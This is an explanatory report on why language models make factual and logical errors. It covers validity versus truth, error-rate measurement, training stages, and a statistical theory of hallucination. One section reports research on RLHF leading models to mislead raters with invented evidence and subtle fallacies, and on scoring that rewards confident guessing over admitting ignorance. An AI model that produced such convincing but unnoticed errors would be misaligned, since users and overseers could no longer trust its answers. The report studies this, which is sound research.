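# Causes of factual error and logical error in language model outputs

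## What factual and logical errors are, and how models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using probabilities learned from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are fluent and mostly right, but an answer may contain a false statement, such as a wrong date or a reference to a book that doesn't exist, or a conclusion that its own reasons do not support.

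Whether training makes factual errors more likely than logical errors is an open question. Developers first train a model on text written mostly by people, and many then reward the answers that people prefer. Either step could favour one kind of error over the other. No study appears to have measured both error rates on a common scale before and after each stage of training, so the evidence is indirect. How much it proves depends a good deal on how one defines "error" and "more likely".

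### Truth and validity

A factual error is a false statement that an output presents as true. A logical error is a self-contradiction, or a reasoning step whose conclusion does not follow from its premises (the statements offered to support it), even if the premises and conclusion are all true.

Logicians have long distinguished factual errors from logical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity concerns only the connection between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion and an invalid argument can have a true one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) illustrates all four combinations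 with dogs and cats, and the table adapts its examples.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are mammals. All cats are mammals. So all dogs are cats. |

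The valid argument about canines and cats has a false premise, but anyone who accepted its premises would have to accept its conclusion. The invalid argument with the true conclusion also has true premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because two groups that both exclude cats need not overlap. The last example has true premises and a false conclusion. According to an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, this is the only combination of truth and falsity that is enough to prove an argument invalid. For any other combination, one has to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

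In this report, "plausible" means likely to be believed by a reader who does not check, and "valid" applies only to arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead call a conclusion "plausible" when it is true, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls any output without errors "valid". Here, "hallucination" means a confident and plausible falsehood, as it does in that paper.

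### Scoring a short answer

Suppose a user asks about Laika and gets this reply: "Laika was a dog that the Soviet Union sent into orbit aboard Sputnik 2. The launch took place on 12 March 1958. The spacecraft had no means of returning to Earth. Laika was therefore the first animal to orbit the planet."

The first, third and fourth sentences are true. The second contains a factual error because its date is invented. Sputnik 2 was launched on 3 November 1957. The "therefore" in the fourth sentence is a logical error because the sentence does not follow from the third. A spacecraft with no way back could also have carried the second animal into orbit.

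Checking each sentence against an encyclopedia would catch the wrong date but miss the faulty conclusion, while checking only the reasoning would catch the conclusion but miss the date. The grading instructions in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore require two independent scores, one for the facts, ignoring logic, and one for the logic, ignoring facts.

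Errors are easier to count if we separate what an answer states outright from what it infers. The reply about Laika states three things outright, each of which could have been a factual error, and makes one inference, which could have been a logical error. If an inferred statement is false, either the inference is faulty or there was an earlier error. That error has already been counted, so the false statement is not counted as another one.

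### Hard cases

A false conclusion validly drawn from a false premise counts as one factual error, at the premise, and no logical error, though many such mistakes look at first like both. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of calculating how many years separate the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope from 2025. The reasoning puts the launch in 1992 and subtracts to get 33. Hubble was launched in 1990, so the answer is wrong, but the subtraction follows from the premise. *AutoData* (2026), a study of how to select training text, applies the same rule to false premises in its labelling instructions. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) labels the later step an "accumulation error" to distinguish it from the original mistake.

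The opposite case, a true conclusion reached by a bad step, is only a logical error. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. They also tested leading models of the time on 32 problems that a small model had only ever got right by flawed reasoning. They found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the problems were chosen for being treacherous, these results are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they do show that a correct final answer doesn't prove the reasoning was correct.

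If an output misstates a theorem, the error is factual, because mathematical truths count here as truths about the world. For example, a model might write that every continuous function is differentiable and conclude that a particular continuous function has a derivative. The inference is valid, but the theorem is false. If the output states a theorem correctly but applies it where its conditions fail, the error is logical. An unsupported conclusion also counts as a logical error if the output never states the theorem, even if a misremembered theorem caused it, because a scorer can judge only what is written. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists misuse of theorems, arithmetic errors and logical errors as separate flaws, which avoids having to classify misuse of theorems as factual or logical.

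Arithmetic slips could be classed as either factual or logical errors. "7 × 8 = 54" is a false statement, but a calculation is also an inference from some numbers to another. *AutoData* counts calculations as reasoning steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues give miscalculation its own category. This report counts slips as logical errors and also records them separately, because the choice can change the totals. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's.

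Some outputs contradict the user's own text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten trials. The user's text is part of the world, so a false report of it is a factual error. If the output reports the text correctly but infers something the text does not support, the error is logical. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, makes the same distinction between what a text states and what it entails. Contradicting the user is not an error in itself, though. A model is right to correct a document that dates Hubble's launch to 1992, because the launch was in 1990.

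### Errors per opportunity

Raw counts of the two kinds of error are close to useless for comparing them, because most writing contains many more claims than inferences. In *AutoData*, a language model labelled some 4.5 million web documents and found an average of 1.8 reasoning steps in each. A long biographical answer might contain forty claims and three inferences. Take 100 such answers, with invented error counts:

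| | Factual | Logical |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 4,000 claims | 300 inferences |
| Errors | 80 | 30 |
| Errors per opportunity | 2% | 10% |
| Answers with at least one | 55% | 27% |

Factual errors are well over twice as common as logical errors by raw count, but logical errors are five times as common per opportunity. Factual errors also appear in a larger share of answers, because forty claims with a small risk of error are more likely to produce at least one error than three inference steps with a larger risk. (If errors occur independently at rate *p* over *n* opportunities, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.) A comparison of the two kinds should therefore use the error rate per opportunity, which is the number of errors divided by the number of claims or inference steps in which that kind of error could have occurred.

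The choice of unit also affects measured accuracy on real data. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o 175 questions on American civil procedure. It chose the right option 74% of the time, and 78% of its premises were free of error, but only 45% of its answers had both the right option and entirely error-free premises. GPT-4o also marked the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

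Error rates per opportunity have their own problems. Claims and inferences that are easy to get right lower the rate. Mishra and colleagues noticed that much of the models' reasoning only restated the supplied material, while most errors fell in the smaller part that inferred something new. Researchers also divide text into different units. *AutoData* counts each move from premise to conclusion, Chen and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, and He and colleagues mark whole sections. Self-contradictions need a separate denominator, the number of pairs of statements, because any two statements can contradict each other. Forty claims make 780 pairs. A fair comparison would at least fix these choices in advance and match the claims and inferences for difficulty.

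### How developers train a model

Training proceeds in stages, and each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. This objective rewards matching the text, whether or not its sentences are true or its arguments valid. The resulting base model is fluent and has learned a great deal, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

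The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, so "human text" is no longer quite the right name for such material. Many developers also add a middle stage of training, with the same objective but more carefully chosen text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included instructions and written-out reasoning in this stage, so a base model may already have been trained on the kind of material that developers used to introduce later.

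In fine-tuning on example answers, the model trains on the same prediction task, but with a much smaller set of questions paired with good replies. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this as bringing out and formatting the base model's existing abilities more than adding new ones.

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of answers, typically from raters who compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and instead adjusts the language model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Preference tuning does not penalise errors that do not affect the judgements.

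In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program or an answer key scores the model's answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports choosing this method because every training question allowed an unambiguous automatic check. This removed the need for a reward model, whose noise could have overwhelmed the learning signal. But the check often covers only the final answer, and Mang and colleagues point out that a bad derivation ending in the right number then gets the same reward as a good one.

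Developers combine these stages in different ways. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. So a comparison of a model "before and after tuning" may reflect the effects of several training stages. It isolates the effect of preference tuning only if nothing else changed in between.

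### What "more likely" can mean

"More likely" can mean happening at a higher rate. In the invented figures above, logical errors are more likely in this sense because they occur in 10% of inferences, while factual errors occur in 2% of claims.

Training could also be said to promote one kind of error more than the other if it increases that kind's rate more. Suppose that preference tuning raised a model's factual error rate from 1% to 2% and its logical error rate from 9% to 10%. The factual rate doubled, while the logical rate grew by a ninth. Tuning therefore increased factual errors more in proportional terms, even though logical errors remained far more frequent. Researchers can make this comparison for preference tuning because they can test the model before and after. This is harder for pretraining, because the model starts with random weights and produces gibberish, which has no meaningful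 error rate. Researchers can instead compare base models trained on different text, or copies of a model saved at different points during pretraining.

"More likely" can also refer to the chance that an error goes unnoticed. If a reader catches 60 of the 80 false claims but only 6 of the 30 bad inferences, a factual error has a 25% chance of going unnoticed and a logical error an 80% chance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with consistency, and as the tasks grew denser they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The chance of missing an error therefore depends on the reader as well as the model. A historian of spaceflight would spot the false launch date in the reply about Laika but might still accept the bad inference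 that follows "therefore".

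## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed at least six reasons why training might lead to factual errors, logical errors or both. Four concern pretraining and two concern later training. Few of these researchers set out to compare the two kinds of error, so no one has stated some of the predictions below, though they follow from the explanations.

### Explanations that start with pretraining

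The sparse-fact explanation starts with the difference between a fact and a rule. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. A rule of inference appears in many texts on unrelated subjects, and a model that has learned it from some can apply it to others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes facts in terms of the information a model must store. A model may work out that an organisation was founded between 1500 and 2025, but identifying the right year among those roughly 500 takes about nine bits of information, which no other fact can supply.

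Pretraining nevertheless rewards a model for producing text like the text it has seen, in which people state birthdays outright. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday therefore tends to give a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this argument for facts with no pattern behind them. Their analysis also covers reasoning errors that occur when a model fits a learnable pattern badly, and they put the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in this category. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) supports the claim about rules. It found that models draw on a more general set of documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones.

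If this explanation is right, a pretrained model should make more factual errors than logical ones, and most of the factual errors should be about things people rarely mention. A larger model should make fewer factual errors because it has room for more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall does improve with size.

The copied-error explanation is that models reproduce mistakes people have written down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it highly probable. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, predicted seven years of bad luck. The paper contrasts such answers with GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123, which reflects poor learning. A larger model learns its training text better, so it should get better at multiplication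 but repeat more superstitions.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) extends the argument to logic. Human text contains reasoning mistakes as well as false statements, and a model that predicts text well must predict both. One example is modus tollens: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; so John doesn't have a pet. This argument is valid, but people often get such inferences wrong, and a model might learn their mistake. The prediction that larger models make more of these mistakes has not held up well. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of eleven tasks where larger models had done worse, still larger ones recovered, and every model in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) scored above 98% on modus tollens. The explanation also doesn't predict which kind of error should be more common, because that depends on how many false statements and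 how many bad arguments the text contains.

The truth-validity association explanation applies only to logical errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in text also have true premises. If so, a model has few chances to learn that truth and validity differ, and may treat a true conclusion as a sign that the argument is valid. This would explain content effects, in which the believability of a conclusion influences judgements of whether an argument is valid. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) similarly suggests that a bias towards believable conclusions helps a model predict text that is mostly believable. It also offers the copied-error explanation as an alternative.

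If models associate truth with validity, they should accept invalid arguments with true conclusions and reject valid arguments with false ones, but make no extra errors when truth and validity agree.

The frequent-association explanation holds that both kinds of error occur because common associations in text crowd out the answer a question calls for. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who directed a film and names a better-known director. According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the error depends on how common a fact is relative to competing facts, so a model can get a fact wrong even when that fact appears fairly often.

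In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) trace two tendencies behind logical errors to pretraining, because models with no later training show both. They asked models whether one sentence follows from another, and argue that models are more likely to answer yes if the training text probably contained the conclusion. That George Bush resided in Texas doesn't imply that he was a politician from Texas, but the second statement probably appeared many times in the training text. The other tendency is a cruder shortcut based on word frequency. "Sprint" implies "run" but not the reverse, and specific words are usually rarer than general ones, so a model can often get the direction right by going from the rarer word to the more common one.

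*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account in which associations compete. The odds of a wrong answer rise the more often its association occurs in text relative to the right answer's. For example, when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which usually suits short distances. This is a logical error, because the user wants to wash the car and therefore needs to take it there. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the competing associations. They expect models to do better where the training text often contained both cues together, in this case the short distance and the car wash.

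### Explanations that start with later training

The unnoticed-error explanation is that preference tuning does not correct errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that correctness, a rater's approval and a high score from a reward model need not coincide. Raters with limited time overlook subtle errors and favour long or assertive answers, and the reward model learns to do the same from their ratings. If an unnoticed error also makes the answer more convincing, as an invented statistic might, tuning can make that kind of error more common.

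RLHF could favour either factual or logical errors, depending on what raters check. Wen and colleagues describe both invented evidence and subtle causal fallacies in a model's output after RLHF.

The rewarded-guessing explanation, also from Kalai and colleagues, is that the way developers score models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so developers who train or select models for high scores end up favouring guesses. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 2.2 points on average, and a model would do best to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents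 this as an addition to the pressure from pretraining. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues say evaluations are part of why hallucinations persist, but not their direct cause.

Guessing most obviously produces factual errors, but it could cause logical errors too. A model that can't complete a proof may also score nothing for admitting it, and could score higher by filling the gap with a step that doesn't follow.

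### Predictions side by side

The table shows how errors should change under each explanation if everything else stays the same.

| Explanation | Kind of error | Training stage | Fact or pattern more common in text | Larger model | Raters better at checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-fact | Factual | Pretraining | Fewer errors about that fact | Fewer errors | Gaps remain, but raters can reward "I don't know" |
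| Copied-error | Both, depending on the text | Pretraining | More errors, if the common pattern is a mistake | More errors, at least up to a point | Fewer errors survive tuning |
| Truth-validity association | Logical, where truth and validity disagree | Pretraining | Little direct effect | Unclear | Fewer errors survive, if raters check the reasoning itself |
| Frequent-association | Both | Pretraining | Fewer errors about common facts, more about their rarer rivals | Possibly more errors | Fewer errors survive tuning |
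| Unnoticed-error | Whichever raters miss | Preference tuning | Fewer errors, because raters know common facts better | Unclear | Fewer errors |
| Rewarded-guessing | Mainly factual | Any later stage that rewards only correct answers | Fewer guesses | Fewer guesses, but no greater readiness to admit ignorance | Little effect if an answer key sets the score |

The predictions about model size are the least certain. A larger model may learn a misleading association more thoroughly, but it may also learn the rule that corrects it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that errors from competing facts increase with model size, whereas the sparse-fact explanation implies that factual errors in general should decrease. Both could be true if larger models learn more facts but are also more likely to replace a fact with a more common competing one.

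### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations disagree mainly about what pretraining does to reasoning. If sparse facts were the full explanation, pretraining would cause factual errors in particular, because text contains plenty of examples of every common rule of inference. The truth-validity and frequent-association explanations imply that plenty of examples may not be enough, because a model can generalise the wrong thing from them. If familiar conclusions and valid arguments nearly always appear together in text, then "accept what is familiar" predicts the next word almost as well as the actual rule, and pretraining does little to teach the model the difference. Which explanation is right therefore depends partly on how often text contains arguments where the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

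The truth-validity and frequent-association explanations are hard to tell apart because people mostly repeat things that are true. They make different predictions about popular myths and about truths that people rarely write down, such as that teapots are smaller than lighthouses. Suppose a model can tell that a myth is false and that the statement about teapots is true. The frequent-association explanation predicts that the model will be more likely to accept a bad argument for the myth than one for the statement about teapots, while the truth-validity explanation predicts the opposite.

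### How they can all be true

The explanations can also apply together, even to a single answer. For example, a user asks who directed an obscure film. The training text mentioned the director once, and the model did not retain the name. It strongly associates similar films with a famous director, so it gives that director's name instead. The model could have answered "I don't know", but its developers had scored it in a way that rewarded guessing. During preference tuning, raters who had never heard of such films had preferred confident answers to hesitant ones. The model then adds that the film was "therefore" shot in colour, which is true but doesn't follow from who directed it. If the model had also learned a false story about the film from a fan site, all six causes would have contributed.

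For this reason, a finding that models make more factual errors than logical ones would not by itself favour any of the six explanations. The sparse-fact and rewarded-guessing explanations predict it. It would also fit the copied-error explanation if text contains more falsehoods than fallacies, the frequent-association explanation if many of the questions had a wrong answer frequently associated with their subject, and the unnoticed-error explanation if raters were better at spotting bad arguments than wrong dates. The truth-validity explanation makes no prediction about factual errors, so it could be correct however many there were. Researchers can learn more by varying one thing, such as how often a fact appears in the training text or how much time raters have, and measuring how each error rate changes.

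### The opposing view

It may also be wrong to expect more factual errors than logical errors. Reasoning may be the weaker ability, and many false statements may occur because a model fails to use facts it has already stored.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compare a fact that a model never stored to an empty shelf, and one it stored but can't recall to a lost key. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They count it as known only if the model can also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. For instance, a model might say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. They conclude that leading models have stored nearly all the facts in their test and that recall is now the main bottleneck. *Thinking to Recall*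 (2026) likewise argues that reasoning before answering lets models recall facts they otherwise fail to produce. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that get a fact wrong midway through a chain of reasoning but right when asked about it separately.

Other work points to reasoning itself as a source of error. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) suggests that on many hard problems, models lack background facts less often than they lack guidance on how to break the problem down, choose a strategy or check a step. *HalluGuard* (2026) attributes most of the errors on two benchmarks to reasoning. One of the benchmarks consists of mathematics problems, though, which require many inferences and few recalled facts, so reasoning could account for a large share of the errors there even if the error rate per inference is low.

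Poor recall and poor reasoning are also different. A model that names the wrong band has made a factual error, even if its weights encode the right name, and it may have made no faulty inference. Models could therefore recall badly and reason well, or the reverse. Frequent associations might explain some failures of recall. Hu and colleagues found that models sometimes chose the wrong one of two scientists even though they correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact. Fame alone did not explain these mistakes, so any associations responsible would have to be more specific, such as a link between a scientist and a particular prize.

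The evidence on recall mainly counts against the simplest form of the sparse-fact explanation, in which models state falsehoods about things they never stored. Frequency can still contribute to errors, because Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. They also took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in pretraining. A model may never have stored a birthday that appears only in one local obituary.

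## Statistical theory of errors from pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical version of the sparse-fact explanation, using as their central example a birthday that appears in a single obituary. They prove that a base model that fits its training text well must make false statements about such facts, at a rate that can be estimated from how many of them appear exactly once in the text. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, so copied mistakes would add to this rate. The paper separately covers errors that arise when a model fits a learnable pattern badly, and most logical errors seem closer to this kind. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect pretraining to produce more factual errors than logical ones, although it doesn't compare the two rates.

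### From writing to classifying

The proof starts from the task of deciding whether a possible output is acceptable or contains an error, which looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues call this task "Is-It-Valid", but "acceptable" is a safer word because they use "valid" to mean free of the errors being studied, not valid in the way an argument is. "I don't know" counts as acceptable.

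Half the items in the test are acceptable outputs, chosen in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be chosen. Answering by coin toss would get half the items wrong on average.

A language model can take this test without being trained as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every output. The rule is to accept an output if its probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible errors. A question about someone's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers (ignoring leap years), so the threshold is 1/364. A model that has learned the date will give it a much higher probability than that and give the other dates much lower ones.

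Kalai and colleagues then prove that, for any base model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (acceptable outputs ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration.

The error rate here is the probability that a model's output contains an error. The factor of two arises because a model can misclassify in either direction, and each kind of misclassification adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. For example, if a model gives a wrong date a probability above 1/364, it will write that date more than 1/364 of the time. The date makes up only 1/728 of the test, because the 364 wrong dates make up half the test in equal parts.

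Now suppose the model gives some right dates too little probability, and answers below the threshold make up 30% of the training text. Rejecting them adds 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate, because acceptable outputs are half the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own answers will also be below the threshold. Nearly all of these must be errors, because each right date below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364. The two correction terms account for the few that are right and for any difference between the model and the training text in the share of answers below the threshold.

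The bound can be very tight. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes its misclassification rate exactly one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

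A model that always answers "I don't know" or only recites documents from an error-free training set never makes an error. The theorem's last term allows for these models, because neither reproduces the overall distribution of the text, so both can be badly miscalibrated.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires much less than that. Its miscalibration term concerns only the outputs to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, and is the difference between their share of the training text and their share of the model's own output. Even a model that gives every output the same probability is calibrated in this sense, so this kind of calibration doesn't show that a model knows anything.

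Pretraining pushes the two totals together. Suppose that outputs above the threshold make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of what the model writes. Raising all their probabilities slightly, and lowering the rest to compensate, would make the training text more probable, which is the goal of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that the miscalibration term equals the slope of the training objective in this direction, here 0.1. As long as the slope isn't zero, the model can improve by rescaling its probabilities this way. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment and has trained long enough to find it.

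There is some evidence that base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's predictions on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2023) reprint those results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but point out that calibration on an exam differs from calibration over what a model writes. They define calibration over pieces of information, because a model can word the same fact in many ways. They note that trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish.

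The bound makes errors unavoidable only for base models, because it depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer only what it can with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can also move a model away from calibration and towards fewer errors, though they argue that the usual ways of grading models work against this.

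### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

The general bound gives a figure only once someone shows the minimum error rate a model must have at classifying. Kalai and colleagues do this for what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. For example, learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's.

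A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training statements. The rate comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings should be of species not yet seen. In the same way, if the singleton rate for birthdays is a fifth, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated model will still give dates for such people about as often as the sources would, but it has no means of choosing the right ones.

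The theorem for arbitrary facts holds with at least 99% probability. With *N* training statements,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − miscalibration.

Suppose the text contains 100 million statements about birthdays and 20 million of them are singletons, so the singleton rate is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. Subtracting both from the singleton rate leaves 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. If the miscalibration term were 0.05, the bound would fall to 13%.

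The result depends heavily on the amount of text, as the table shows for a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration.

| Training statements | Third term | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The third term allows for chance, mainly for the possibility that the singleton rate poorly estimates what the text has missed. It shrinks as the sample grows, but this doesn't mean that models trained on less text make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. With 100 million statements, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the theory leaves only a narrow range for the error rate of the best calibrated model.

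The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 20 million people's birthdays appeared once each and 4 million people's appeared twenty times each, the text would contain 100 million statements and the singleton rate would be 20%, although 83% of the people would be singletons. The predicted error rate is likewise an average over questions, with each person's birthday asked about as often as it appears in the text. A user who asked only about obscure people would get wrong dates far more than 18% of the time, while one who asked about Einstein would hardly ever get a wrong date.

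Cleaning up the training text would not be enough either. The theorem already assumes that every statement in the text is true, and it holds however many "I don't know" answers the text contains. A calibrated model would give those answers about as often as they appear in the text and would still invent dates the rest of the time.

The result extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, which covered a model writing without a prompt and did not account for "I don't know" responses. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts describe something that no other post mentions, about half of the similar statements from a calibrated model should be false. Kalai and colleagues discuss the opposite extreme, the capitals of countries, in the 2026 version of their paper. Training text states each capital many times, so the singleton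 rate is zero and the bound implies no minimum error rate. Models do rarely get capitals wrong.

### Errors from poor models

A model can also make errors about things its training text covers thoroughly. Kalai and colleagues prove this for trigram models with two prompts: "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to choose the next word, so it assigns the same next-word probabilities after both prompts. If it writes "her" 80% of the time, it is wrong 20% of the time after the first prompt and 80% of the time after the second. Whatever the percentage, the average error rate over both prompts is one half. More training text would not reduce it, and this version of the bound does not assume calibration.

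Letter counting is a more modern example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives text as tokens (here perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and found the single D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 succeeded by making better use of the same information. They conclude that V3 was the poorer model for the task.

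Invented references to books and articles probably belong here too. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear in many places, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else, and Kalai and colleagues observe that a neural network stores information less reliably than a database.

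The distinction between arbitrary facts and poor models does not match the distinction between factual and logical errors. Errors about arbitrary facts are all factual, but a poor model can produce both factual and logical errors. Invented references and miscounted letters are both factual errors.

### Where rules of inference fit

Kalai and Vempala come closest to addressing logical errors directly. They contrast arbitrary facts with "systematic" ones such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out after learning how to compare numbers. They see "no statistical reason" for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts, and add that people often class mistakes about these facts as reasoning or arithmetic errors.

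Rules of inference are systematic in this sense. Inferences, unlike birthdays, share forms that a model can learn once and reuse, and the sparse-fact explanation starts from this difference. Almost every particular inference in a text is a singleton, because few writers draw the same conclusion from the same premises in the same words. A base model should therefore get nearly every inference wrong if rarity were all that mattered. In learning theory, the number of examples needed depends on how many different patterns the learner must distinguish, so a learner may need only a few examples to learn a simple rule but must see every entry in a list of unrelated facts.

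This removes one cause of logical errors, but it doesn't show that they are rare. Sometimes a rule is short and well known but takes too much computation to apply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decryption. The encryption method may be public, but recovering the text without the key would take an infeasible amount of computation. Similarly, when statements are built with "and", "or" and "not", every known method of checking whether a conclusion follows from a list of them can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the list. A model that answers such a question at once will often be guessing, even if it has learned every rule involved.

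The bound assumes that users' questions resemble the training text, and unfamiliar questions are another source of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is unlike most of their training data. The truth-validity association explanation describes a similar failure on valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones. The statistical theory doesn't predict which of two patterns a model will learn when both fit the training text.

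The bound is also weak when errors are concentrated on one tempting answer. For example, a question might have one right answer and 1,000 possible wrong ones, and a model might give the right answer 70% of the time and the same fallacious answer 30% of the time. Both answers are above the threshold, so the model misclassifies only one of the 1,000 errors, and the miscalibration term is zero. The lower bound is then exactly zero, although the model is wrong 30% of the time. Guesses at an unknown birthday are spread thinly over hundreds of dates, and the bound counts nearly all of them. People tend to fall for the same few fallacies, and if models do too, the bound will leave out most of those errors. Part of the contrast between birthdays and logic may therefore come from the method of proof.

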